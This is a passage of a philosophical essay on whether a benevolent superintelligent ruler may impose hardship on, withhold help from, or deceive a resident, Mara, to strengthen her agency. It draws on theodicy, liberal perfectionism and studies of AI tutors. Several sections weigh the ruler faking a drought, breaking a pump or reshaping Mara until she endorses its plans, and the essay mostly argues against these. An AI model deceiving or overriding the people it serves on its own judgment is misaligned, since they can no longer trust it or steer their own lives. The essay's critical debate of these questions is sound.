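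If the ruler is close enough to help, it probably should not refuse to rescue climbers because they agreed beforehand not to be rescued. Mountaineers accept that nobody may be able to reach them, but they would think badly of a team that could reach a dying climber and stayed in camp because the climber had signed a form. The ruler could instead keep its rescuers two days' journey away, at the climbers' request. The risk would then be real, and nobody would have to refuse a dying person's plea.

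### The AI that wants you to have a million dollars

The ruler may not need to add any hardship if the problem is how it helps. *Free to Optimize* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2009) describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future, imperfectly but well enough to see how actions lead to consequences. A helper also steers that future, in roughly the same direction. Human helpers still leave people plenty to do because they cannot foresee or control very much, but a superintelligence might leave them nothing.

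Yudkowsky thinks strong help can do harm in two ways. It can cut the link between people's choices and what happens to them, so that things turn out equally well whatever they do. It can also remove the motive to try, if people believe the help is completely reliable. For example, some rich children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund could still do all sorts of things but have no strong reason to. He adds that not every overhelped child withers, and that genes matter as well as upbringing.

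He explains how help can cut the link by imagining an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that you will make $999,750 if it leaves you alone, so it gives you $250 and goes away. You work as you would have anyway and end up with exactly a million. On one view, you earned 99.975% of the money and the AI hardly helped. On another view, your work made no difference, because if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million.

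A different AI gives you $1,000,000 outright, whatever it expects you to do. You earn your $999,750 on top and finish with $1,999,750. This gift is four thousand times as large, yet the result depends much more on you. Let e be what you would earn, and assume that the forecasts are right and that the gifts do not change how hard you work. Your total is then

topping-up AI: max(e, 1,000,000)

flat-gift AI: e + 1,000,000

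| What you earn | Gift from the topping-up AI | Your total | Gift from the flat-gift AI | Your total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,200,000 |

Under the topping-up AI, each dollar you earn below the million reduces the gift by a dollar, so you end up just as rich as if you had earned nothing. Under the flat-gift AI, each dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. The flat gift is larger, but it leaves more of the outcome to you because it does not shrink as you earn more.

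You cannot tell from the size of an AI's gift how much it has left up to you. Suppose it gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750. You receive the same money and do the same work as you would under an AI that gives a flat $1,000,000, but if you had been going to earn less, this one would have given you more. An imagined critic in Yudkowsky's essay objects that a helper would then have to worry about how it makes decisions as well as what it does. Yudkowsky answers that people care only about the result in some matters, such as a cure for cancer, but care about how they reach it in others. Readers who commented on the essay suggested looking at what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, and whether the outcomes would have differed in proportion.

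One might object that your work still matters under the topping-up AI, because once it leaves, you will have only $250 if you stop working. Yudkowsky's reply draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very reliable predictor has already filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expects you to choose. He thinks you should choose as though your choice determined what the predictor did, and many philosophers disagree. Mara does not have to take a side, because her ruler never leaves. If it tops up her income every month, she can be lazy for a month and see her next payment rise. The same applies to help other than money, such as quietly repairing every mistake the council makes.

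The flat gift makes people's efforts count again, but many may make no effort, because people who already have a million dollars have less reason to earn another. The ruler could restore the pressure on them only by giving less. Yudkowsky also mentions changing people so that they do not relax when they expect help, but he would rather change their surroundings first.

His reason for restraint is that he does not want an outside agent to steer his life too tightly, and he says that an AI must respect this wish because his values are "not up for grabs". Mara does not share the wish, but the same reasoning protects her, because her values are not up for grabs either.

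### Better rules and no further help

Yudkowsky takes his remedy from the law, where judges follow earlier decisions even when they could think of better ones, because people can make plans only if they know what the courts will do. Gravity is even more predictable. People pray to anything that resembles a god, he says, but instead of praying to gravity to spare their aeroplane, they learn how it works and design the wings accordingly. So a superintelligence might give people a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and otherwise leave them alone. He offers this as a minimum that any other plan should match.

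A few weeks earlier, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he had pictured the AI setting up such a world, fading into the background and vanishing once nobody needed it. He also said that he could not program this picture into an AI meant to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that choosing that aim still expresses what the chooser loves. Hanson thought many people would see an attempt to put an AI in charge of the world as an act of war against them.

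A reader of *Free to Optimize* objected to this remedy because the improvements people want may be too complicated to work like gravity. A rule such as "Nobody drowns by accident" requires something to tell an accident from a dive or a stunt. If that takes intelligence, people will be living under an alien mind that looks like a law of nature. Another commenter answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet people can predict their decisions because people and judges think alike. The same commenter admitted that this doesn't apply to a mind much smarter than ours. The rules would therefore have to be crude, which would let more people get hurt.

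The ruler's foresight is also a problem. If the ruler can predict how every possible set of rules would affect every resident, and picks the set under which Mara joins the council at fifty, it is still steering her. To avoid this, it would have to choose the rules for general reasons, without checking what would happen to her, and she would have to trust that it hadn't checked.

Then it would have to do nothing, even when a child fell into the river. It would also have to stop running Mara's affairs, since every instruction she gives it is a prayer in Yudkowsky's sense. The rules could still be generous. A machine on each street might supply a fixed range of meals and repairs to anyone who asked, without guessing what they would like. Mara could live comfortably on what it supplied. She would have to make some small decisions, but nobody would have put her in danger to make her do so.

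In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* (2023), Nate Soares, who also writes on the risks of advanced AI, agrees that an AI could drain the joy and meaning from life by giving everyone whatever they asked for. He guesses that a good future leaves people real decisions with real consequences, room to fail, and obstacles to overcome. But he would end senseless deaths and keep brief lapses of judgement from having horrific, irreversible consequences. By this standard, a ruler may let people who mend a pump badly go without baths for a week, but must not let them catch cholera.

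One reader of Soares's essay suspected that a problem absorbs people partly because a lot depends on solving it. If so, removing the worst dangers also removes some of the most satisfying work. This is probably true, but it is a poor reason to keep the dangers. As the reader said, no sane person would refuse to press a button that ended cancer, even though the fight against it inspires many researchers.

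### Hick and the making of souls

Religious thinkers have spent far longer on the similar question of why a benevolent and vastly more powerful being would leave people in difficulty. Their attempts to reconcile God's goodness with the existence of evil are called theodicies. John Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, argues that the world is a place of "soul-making", where free but unfinished people can develop by dealing with real tasks and dangers. He thinks sceptics judge it as if God had been building a cage for a pet and had made it uncomfortable.

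Hick imagines a world without pain. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, a robbed bank would fill up again, and a child who fell from a height would float to the ground. Nobody would need to work, because idleness would do no harm. Nature would have to operate by "special providences", making an exception whenever someone was about to get hurt, so scientists would have no stable laws to discover. Courage would be pointless, and people could not form the idea of generosity. Hick concludes that this would be the worst possible world for developing character.

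The world he describes is imaginary, but a superintelligence could build much of it, and Mara's ruler nearly has. His complaint about special providences is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about meddling gods, though Yudkowsky's doesn't depend on religion.

Hick probably overstates how much danger people need to develop character. In a town where nobody could be injured, someone could still betray a friend and might need courage to apologise. A cellist would need patience even if she were in no danger of starving. The abilities that interest the ruler, such as judgement and planning, need choices with consequences, but those consequences can be as harmless as a ruined supper.

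Even if people need some hardship in order to grow, the world seems to contain far more than enough. The philosopher James Sterba, whose argument the Church Times summarises, holds that a good God would prevent horrendous evils that human freedom does not strictly require. Hick argues, according to EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick*, that undeserved and excessive misery creates a sense of mystery, which itself helps to make souls. The article notes that someone would still have to show that the benefit outweighed the misery. A ruler could not use Hick's argument, whatever its merits as theology, because the ruler would have to hurt people for no reason they could discover, and explaining the reason would remove the mystery.

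Hardship also ruins some people. Hick admits that it can lead to "resentment, fear, grasping selfishness, and disintegration of character", so his theory needs a life after death in which soul-making can continue. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), he says that every life must be perfected in the end and every suffering must prove to have served God's purpose, because otherwise God is either less than perfectly loving or less than fully in control. He expects everyone to share in an endless good and to see that it was worth any finite suffering on the way. He does not mean that people will receive compensation in proportion to their injuries.

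Mara's ruler cannot offer such a future. It might lengthen lives by centuries, but it cannot promise eternal life or bring back a drowned child. If its flood leaves a resident bitter and afraid, he may stay that way.

The ruler could try to foresee who would break under hardship, and spare them. But then a flood, for example, would stop at the doors of fragile people, and everyone it reached would know that the ruler expected them to cope. Such exceptions would bring back special providences, and the danger would no longer be quite real. A ruler that keeps to general laws will break somebody sooner or later, but adjusting those laws to each person would defeat much of the purpose of the hardship.

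### What a benefactor may impose

Richard Swinburne (2025), in *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, argues that benefactors have some right to make people suffer without their agreement. Parents may put a child through painful treatment or send her to a school she dislikes, and a reasonably just state may tax its citizens. Swinburne sets two limits. The suffering must not outweigh the benefits that the benefactor has provided and is likely to provide. It must also be the only way to make a comparable good possible, by which he means that the expected value must not be negative:

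P(good) × G − P(bad) × B ≥ 0

Here G is how good the good result would be, and B is how bad the bad result would be. If G is 2 and B is 1, and one or the other must happen, the chance of the good result needs to be only one in three. A ruler would then be allowed to break the pump even if each resident was twice as likely to suffer from it as to gain. Swinburne also allows the good to go to someone other than the sufferer. He thinks parents in a war zone may let one baby undergo a painful bone marrow transplant to save its twin. By the same reasoning, a ruler might be allowed to make Mara go thirsty so that a neighbour could learn plumbing.

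The limit concerning benefits hardly restrains the ruler, since it has given Mara nearly everything she has. Swinburne similarly argues that God has a greater right than parents to impose suffering because God gives so much more. But giving someone benefits is a strange way to acquire a right to make them suffer. An uncle who buys you a house does not gain the right to burn down its shed, even if you would learn a lot by rebuilding it.

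The requirement that there be no other way is much harder for a ruler to meet than for God. Swinburne most values a free and serious choice between good and evil, which he thinks requires that people really can do harm, so even God could not provide that choice without the possibility of harm. But a ruler can use lessons, games and small consequences to teach people to plan a week, so real danger will hardly ever be the only way to teach such a skill. For people who think that facing danger is itself worthwhile, the ruler can open the valley.

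Mara's lack of consent also matters more than a child's. Swinburne points out that parents and the state begin helping us when we are too young to agree to any terms. Mara was an adult when she asked the ruler to run her affairs, and it could have told her then that it would sometimes break her pump. Children born in the town are different, because letting them climb trees they may fall out of is an ordinary part of raising them.

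David McNaughton (2002), in *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, denies that care-givers have the right Swinburne claims for them. He defends the traditional view that nobody may inflict great evil on one person for a greater good. This seems right, and caring for someone is, if anything, a further reason not to use them this way. The view less clearly forbids minor hardships, such as a week without baths.

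Swinburne's God can also compensate people in a life after death. *God's Right* (1998) says that God must do so if their lives on earth are bad on balance, although Swinburne thinks that being of use by suffering is already some compensation. *God's less social side*, a review in Times Higher Education, calls the afterlife a trump card. A ruler could compensate its victims only with earthly pleasures, which Mara already gets by asking.

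Luck's comparison between God and a friendly superintelligence was about domination, and it works less well for hardship. In a theodicy, the world already contains suffering, and the question is whether a good God could have had reasons to allow it. Hick calls this a modest and negative task, and says nobody can show that each particular pain serves a purpose. Someone can accept all of this and still want doctors to cure every patient they can. Mara's ruler could relieve hardship as doctors do, but it is considering whether to create hardship for people who have none.

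Swinburne thinks a benefactor must eventually give up if the other person keeps refusing. A rejected suitor may propose many times but not for ever, because the beloved has a right to decide, and even God "should be willing in the end to take no for an answer". But he is writing about people who reject goodness altogether, while Mara has rejected only the council and the workshop.

### James's army against nature

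Humans have had similar plans for one another. In *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), the American philosopher William James proposed drafting all young people for some years into an army that would fight nature instead of other people. They would dig coal, build roads, wash dishes and go out with the fishing fleets in December. James was a pacifist, but he thought that military life taught virtues that a peaceful society would still need. He expected the work to knock "the childishness" out of the young and to give the rich among them healthier sympathies. He also thought it unfair that some people had nothing but toil all their lives while others never had any.

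A ruler could copy several good features of this plan. James was open about its purpose, the service would end after a fixed time, and recruits would have some choice of job. But James's recruits would also have dug coal that people needed, and the rich among them would have taken on some of the work of tired laborers. A superintelligence needs no miners, so it would have to switch off its machines and make people dig by hand, which would give no worker a rest. The only reason left for the plan would be its effect on character.

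Even that effect may not be what the ruler wants. James hoped to preserve fearlessness, contempt for softness, and obedience to command. A camp that taught these might make Mara hardier but no better at running her own life.

### Whether the ruler may lie about the danger

Real hardship injures people, and voluntary hardship does not affect Mara, so the ruler may be tempted to deceive people. It could invent a drought, or say it will not rescue anyone and then do so if things go badly. Yudkowsky considers the second option, since people relax only because they believe help will come. He says this did not work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two heads of the US central bank, presumably because investors expected a rescue anyway.

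A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but Yudkowsky still objects because people want some things about their lives to be true, not just to seem true. Someone who wants to steer her own life does not get that by falsely believing she does, just as someone who wants a love affair does not want a puppet that only appears conscious.

Mara has no wish to steer her life, so this argument does not cover her. But a false drought would still wrong her. She would be afraid for no reason, and the ruler would be controlling her actions by controlling her beliefs, which Raz counts as manipulation. The deception would also spoil the training. Suppose she rations the water, calms the neighbours and finds a spring. She has reasoned well about a situation that does not exist, and she is proud of having saved the street. If she ever finds the full tank behind the hill, she will feel like a fool,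 so the ruler can preserve her pride only by keeping up the lie.

Faking a hardship also affects the other residents. If they discover that the ruler faked a drought, some of them will assume the next real flood is fake too and do nothing. If the ruler lies well enough that they never find out, they have no way to check what it tells them about more important things, such as how to take back control of their affairs.

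People can agree to some deception in advance. Pilots practise for emergencies without knowing which one the simulator will produce, and a hospital can warn its staff that some of next month's alarms will be drills. Alexander imagines someone choosing to live as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of their real life. This agreement is much riskier because a person who has forgotten it cannot ask to leave. The ruler would have to wake them now and then and ask whether they wanted to go on.

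The ruler does not have to announce everything it intends. It may tell the town that it will not say whether it would mend the next broken pump, so people would have to prepare for either possibility. It could also truthfully promise never to let anyone die of thirst, but warn that it may leave them to carry their own water for a week. Some people will be careless because they trust the promise, and Mara may not get off the sofa. The ruler has to accept that, because it could frighten her into action only by making the danger real or by lying to her.

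## Whether effort that people do not value does them any good

Suppose Mara goes to the workshop every Tuesday because she will lose something she needs if she stays away, and she still thinks it is pointless. The ruler may have wronged her, but it may also have failed to help her, because an activity she does not value may add nothing to her life. If so, a benevolent ruler would have no reason to push her, even if it had the right to.

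### Humboldt and Kant

Wilhelm von Humboldt made an early version of this argument in *The Limits of State Action*, written in his twenties but published in full only after his death. He held that people's true purpose is to develop their powers as fully and harmoniously as they can, and that they need freedom and a variety of situations to do so. He thought governments should protect people from foreign enemies and from one another, but do nothing more to promote their welfare. He argued that people who get used to guidance soon give up what independence they have left, stop feeling responsible for how things turn out, and help their neighbours less because they expect the state to do it.

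Humboldt's argument counts against both of the ruler's policies. Complete service weakens Mara in the way he describes, but a programme to make her stronger is still official care, which he also opposed. He thought that whatever a person does not freely choose "does not enter into his very being", so the person does it with mechanical exactness and no real energy.

Humboldt's claim about free choice is too broad. Children don't choose to learn their first language or to read, and both become part of who they are. Humboldt took charge of Prussian education in 1809 and helped to found the University of Berlin, so in practice he let the state help develop people's abilities. His point is more convincing about adults who already have a way of life and are following somebody else's plan for a better one.

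Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that others can force a person to perform actions that serve some end, but can never force that person to have the end. His argument doesn't depend on how people react to guidance. The ruler can make Mara saw planks, but it can't make her want to build a good table. She could become quite good at sawing without caring about tables. The limit matters more for her ability to run her own life, which consists largely of setting ends.

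### The endorsement constraint

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka developed these thoughts into an argument that no life goes better when others lead it "from the outside", by values the person does not hold. Under this endorsement constraint, an activity improves someone's life only if they see value in it. Kymlicka accepts that people can be wrong about what is valuable, so he thinks the activity must also be worthwhile. On his view, a government that makes people do something worthwhile to improve their lives will fail if they see no value in it.

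Whether such effort does people any good depends largely on what counts as valuing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Wall imagines citizens with no opinion about art who visit museums because the government gives them a tax break for it. The visits do them no good if they must believe art is valuable in order to benefit, but may do them some good if it is enough that they don't feel alienated from what they are doing. On the second reading, the ruler could benefit Mara if she went to the workshop without caring either way, but not if she resented being there.

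Thomas Hurka, whose perfectionism allows the ruler to do more than Raz's does, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the endorsement constraint, as Sládeček explains in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (2021). On the strong version, an activity that a person doesn't endorse has no value. Hurka finds this absurd, and Sládeček illustrates the objection with Kafka, who did not think his own manuscripts fit to publish. On the weak version, an unendorsed activity has some value, and endorsement adds much more.

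Only the strong version rules out forcing people to use their abilities. Suppose that, on the weak version, an evening in the workshop is worth 10 to Mara if she values it and 6 if she doesn't, while an evening on the sofa, which she does value, is worth 4. Forcing her into the workshop then raises the value of her evening from 4 to 6. On the strong version, the forced evening is worth 0, so forcing her makes her worse off.

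The example of Kafka shows that a book can be excellent even when its author thinks it is worthless. But it supports Hurka less than it seems to, because the constraint is about what is good for the author, and the example doesn't show that writing the book was good for him. If Mara were made to build a beautiful chair under protest, the town would gain the chair, but the month she spent on it might still have been wasted for her.

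Wall has a better objection, that the constraint generalises from unusually favourable examples. The standard example is religious worship. A person who kneels and recites prayers without believing them is hardly worshipping, so forcing people to go to church gives them nothing that a believer gets from it. Friendship works in much the same way. But a vaccine protects people who think it is useless, and someone who learned to swim under protest can still save themselves from drowning.

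Planning a week is partly like swimming and partly like worship. Mara could learn to do it without caring about it, and the skill would make her safer if the ruler ever failed. But the ruler's larger hope is that her life will be her own, and this good seems much more like worship, because it partly consists in her caring how things turn out. The constraint is therefore a weak objection to the yearly practice that keeps her able to leave the arrangement, and quite a strong objection to a programme meant to make her evenings more fulfilling.

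### Dworkin's challenge model

Ronald Dworkin offered a deeper reason for the constraint in his Tanner Lecture, *Foundations of Liberal Equality*. Rawls had wanted people to set aside their views of the good life in politics. *How Liberal is Liberal Equality?*, a comment on the lecture, says that Dworkin instead tried to make liberal politics continuous with personal ethics, so that people would support it out of conviction.

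Dworkin distinguishes judging a life by its impact, meaning how much better it leaves the world, from judging it by how skilfully the person meets the challenge of living. A perfect dive leaves nothing behind, but it was still worth doing well. On the challenge model, the person's endorsement of how they live is part of what makes the performance good, not an extra that improves it. If somebody else decides how a person should live and makes them do it, the performance isn't really theirs.

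The model also gives a reason against removing bad options. Dworkin denies that a challenge becomes better when others have "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized" it in advance. Those words fairly describe Mara's present life, since the ruler clears away every difficulty before it reaches her, but she asked for this. A person who hires a guide to climb a mountain also simplifies the climb, and that may be a wise choice.

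A ruler that read Dworkin might reason that, if a good life is a skilful response to circumstances, it should give Mara circumstances that call for more skill. This doesn't clearly conflict with Dworkin's model, because an obstacle that someone designed can test people as well as a natural one, as a crossword does. But Mara has to judge for herself what a good response would be, and she might decide that a good response is to leave the challenge alone.

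In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin stated two principles that McClain and Fleming quote in *Dworkin's Perfectionism* (2015). Under the principle of self-respect, each person must treat it as important that their life be "a successful performance rather than a wasted opportunity". Under the principle of authenticity, each person is responsible for deciding what counts as success. The ruler could appeal to the first principle when it argued with Mara, but the second leaves the decision to her. McClain and Fleming add that Dworkin gave governments considerable freedom to encourage people to use their rights responsibly, as long as governments did not compel the final decision.

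The challenge model explains well why a dictated life seems empty, but it is not a complete account of a good life. Being loved and hearing music are good for people, though neither takes much skill. Mara's life contains some goods of this kind. If they can improve a life without being performances, the model doesn't justify applying the endorsement constraint to them, and the constraint needs some other support there.

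### Forbidding one thing and compelling another

Hurka also points out that the constraint applies mainly to making people do things. Suppose someone can choose among ten activities, ranked from best to worst, and the government bans only the tenth. They don't have to take up anything they think worthless, since they can still choose among the other nine by their own judgment. If the tenth was worthless, the ban may move them to something better that they do value.

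Sládeček replies that even a worthless activity may give pleasure, which a ban takes away. He is also troubled by Hurka's example, a ban on homosexuality. Hurka uses it because people who want the ban regard homosexuality as an evil, not just as a less valuable way to live. Sládeček answers that this is the belief of particular groups and cannot justify a law. The example also shows what is wrong with counting activities as if they were interchangeable. Such a ban takes away a gay man's chance of sharing his life with someone he loves, and the nine activities left on a list of ten do not make up for that.

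Hurka's distinction helps the ruler less than it seems to, because idleness isn't a single activity. To end Mara's idleness by bans alone, the ruler would have to forbid the sofa, the garden bench, the long bath and so on until only useful occupations remained, and by then it would be compelling her to work. Banning a single service would leave her more choice. If the ruler refused to run anyone's entire life but still did most things people asked for, Mara could leave her week unplanned, follow a fixed routine or let a friend decide. The endorsement constraint gives little reason to object to that policy, though the policy would still take away an arrangement she values, and nobody knows whether she would replace it with anything better.

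Hurka goes further and accepts mild coercion that gives people a better motive. He imagines a philosopher who believes that reading philosophy is the best use of an evening but is too weak-willed to turn off the television. His wife forces or tricks him into reading, and he is later glad of it. Sládeček thinks people permit their families to do such things but do not permit the police to. Mara's case also differs because she does not believe that the workshop is better.

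### When approval comes afterwards

Richard Arneson, an American philosopher who rejects the constraint, argues that people pushed into a way of life may come to value it as the best for them, when they would otherwise have drifted between goals without really caring about any of them. If endorsement is what matters, forcing people might produce more of it than leaving them alone.

Sládeček doubts that this justifies the push. Someone may think hard-won achievements are more valuable than drinking beer on the couch and still strongly object to being dragged off it. A person may also drift happily when single, settle down after starting a family, and see no reason to regret the earlier years. He also points out that people can approve of a policy without wanting the thing it supports. Many adults think schools should teach Shakespeare but never read one of his plays again. Mara might likewise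 be glad that her town has a council, and even vote to keep it, even if sitting on it would do her no good.

Dworkin conceded that later approval can sometimes count, but only if the interference is short and mild enough that people lose little if they never come to approve. It also must not work by damaging their ability to think critically about the change. He thought that threats of punishment do this, so even a sincere conversion under threat does not show that the threat improved anyone's life. *Liberalism and Paternalism*, a critique of his argument, calls these limits arbitrary. It also says that he neglects how often people hold their convictions without much reflection, and that the law inevitably helps to shape those convictions.

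The critique has some force under a human government, since it is hard to say why approval after six months of compulsory lessons should count and approval after six years should not. The second limit looks much less arbitrary when the ruler is a superintelligence, which could produce sincere approval of almost anything. Without some rule about methods, it could satisfy the endorsement constraint by altering Mara until she endorsed whatever it had planned.

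The ruler can predict Mara's approval without producing it. If she will love woodwork after six weeks, the ruler's knowledge of this doesn't make her love of it any less her own. Good teachers often make such predictions. A correct prediction would show that the later weeks were probably good for her, but not that the first six were, or that the ruler was entitled to impose them.

If the ruler gets a woman to approve of doing woodwork, whether her approval is evidence that woodwork suits her depends on how the ruler produced it. If the same method could have made her just as enthusiastic about counting pebbles, her enthusiasm for woodwork is no evidence that it suits her. If the ruler instead gave her a lathe, a patient teacher and time to form an opinion, the method would probably have failed with the pebbles, so her approval would be some evidence that woodwork suits her. The ruler could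 also explain afterwards exactly what it did. Her approval would be worth little if it disappeared when she heard the explanation, and more if it survived, provided that the ruler had not arranged for that too.

A person's approval can also change over time. If the ruler pushed Mara into committee work at forty, she might be grateful at fifty and think at seventy that she had wasted her best years on it. Supporters of the constraint would have to say which opinion determines whether the work did her good. Otherwise, the ruler could cite her gratitude at fifty simply because it supports the ruler's decision.

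### What rewards do to interest

Experiments can test some of the factual questions in this dispute, such as whether payment makes people lose interest, whether people who have to take part begin to take it seriously, and whether people learn more from an assistant that limits its help. Researchers can measure skill, persistence and motivation, but not whether using these abilities made anyone's life better. Even with a perfect record of what Mara could do and how much she enjoyed it, Raz, Kymlicka and Hurka would still disagree about what it was worth.

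Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, tested nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out during free play. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing with the pens, compared with about 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise certificate.

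Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments of this kind in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Researchers usually measure intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake, by stopping the rewards, leaving people alone and seeing whether they carry on. Rewards for taking part reduced it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33, but not when the praise seemed meant to control people.

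The paper was part of a long dispute. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards generally do little harm, except when people expect to be paid merely for doing a task. They and Katherine Banko replied to Deci and colleagues in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues* (2001), which covered 145 studies. They found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks, and that for interesting tasks the harm depended on how the experimenters tied the reward to performance. The two sides partly agree, since Deci and colleagues also found that rewards did not undermine motivation for dull tasks, where people had little interest to lose.

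Mara finds planning a week dull, so the bonus of 20 units is unlikely to spoil her enjoyment of it. The bonus may do more harm to her neighbours. If the ruler pays everyone who runs their own affairs, it pays thousands of people for something they already enjoyed, and some of them may begin to think of it as a job. A ruler that wanted an active town might do better to pay no bonus and tell people truthfully when they had done something well.

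Payment can also start a habit. In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid students to go to a gym several times in a month, and attendance stayed higher after the payments stopped. All of the increase came from people who had not gone regularly before. This supports Arneson's suggestion that people may keep up what they were first induced to do. But many people who avoid the gym wish they went, and the experiment doesn't show that payment would work on someone like Mara, who has no such wish.

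### Paying or forcing people to vote

Experiments on voting test more directly the ruler's hope that pushing people into public life will make them think about it. *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?* (Loewen, Milner and Hicks 2008) reports one conducted during the 2007 Quebec election. The researchers paid 121 students at a Montreal college to complete two surveys, and half of the students also had to vote to get the money. Those students ended up little or no more informed about politics, or engaged in it, than the others. But with about sixty people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a modest effect.

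Victoria Shineman got a more hopeful result in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2018). During a city election in San Francisco, she paid a randomly chosen group to vote, and these people learned more about the election than those in the control group. One possible reason for the difference is that a city ballot covers many unfamiliar offices and local measures, so a person who is going to vote anyway has a lot to find out. The result still shows that some people who take part for money also do some of the thinking.

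The evidence from compulsory voting laws is less encouraging. In Brazil, people may vote at sixteen and must vote from eighteen. Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Renata Rizzi (2014), in *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, compared young people under and over eighteen and found no effect of the requirement on what they knew about politics. The Swiss canton of Vaud used to penalise people who did not vote in federal referendums. According to Michael Bechtel, Dominik Hangartner and Lukas Schmid (2018), in *Compulsory Voting, Habit Formation, and Political Participation*, this raised turnout by about 30 percentage points but did little for other kinds of political participation, and the effect on turnout quickly disappeared once voting became voluntary again.

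People can obey an order to vote by marking a piece of paper without thinking. Mara could likewise obey an order to plan her week by copying out last week's plan. If the ruler checked her plans and sent back the lazy ones, the Vaud result suggests that she might stop making an effort as soon as the checking stopped. If the ruler wants her to deliberate, it will probably have more success with a decision whose details she has some reason to care about. The voters in San Francisco may have had such a reason.

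### AI tools that hold back

The ruler's gentlest way to make people think is to help them without doing the whole job. Several trials have tested this with AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics in four sessions, using either only their books and notes, an ordinary chat assistant, or an AI tutor that gave hints and avoided giving answers. Both AI tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers also gave the tutor the correct solutions and common pupil mistakes.

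During practice, pupils with the ordinary assistant scored 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% better. In a later exam without the tools, pupils who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the tutor did about as well. Holding back therefore prevented the damage, but it did not teach the pupils any more than their books did. Those who had used the ordinary assistant also did not realise that they had learned less, which is a reason not to rely on Mara's own impression of whether her judgement is fading.

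Other tutors have done better. *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. The tutor was LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and human tutors approved its messages before pupils saw them. Pupils who had worked with it solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with a human tutor alone. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students a GPT-4 tutor that took them through problems a step at a time. The students learned more in less time than they did in a well-taught class, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated. Both trials show that an AI tutor can teach well, but neither compared its tutor with a tool that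 simply gave answers, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers.

Adults at work can lose out in the same way as the Turkish pupils. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions.

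*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), by Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues, is the most relevant study on who should decide when people get help. They gave chess students a training program with AI advice. Students who could ask for advice whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those for whom the program decided when to offer it improved by 64%. A ruler could take this as evidence that people ask for help too soon and that it should ration help. That seems right for the chess students, who joined a club to get better at chess, and many of them would probably accept the rationing if they saw the figures. Mara, however, has not joined anything like a chess club and isn't asking for help in order to improve.

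Help may also change how willing people are to try. Grace Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people did worse on their own and gave up more often than those who had not had one. The experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. If ten minutes can do this, twenty years of complete service might make any effort feel much more unpleasant to Mara than to someone used to it. The ruler should tell her this when it offers her gentle lessons in planning.
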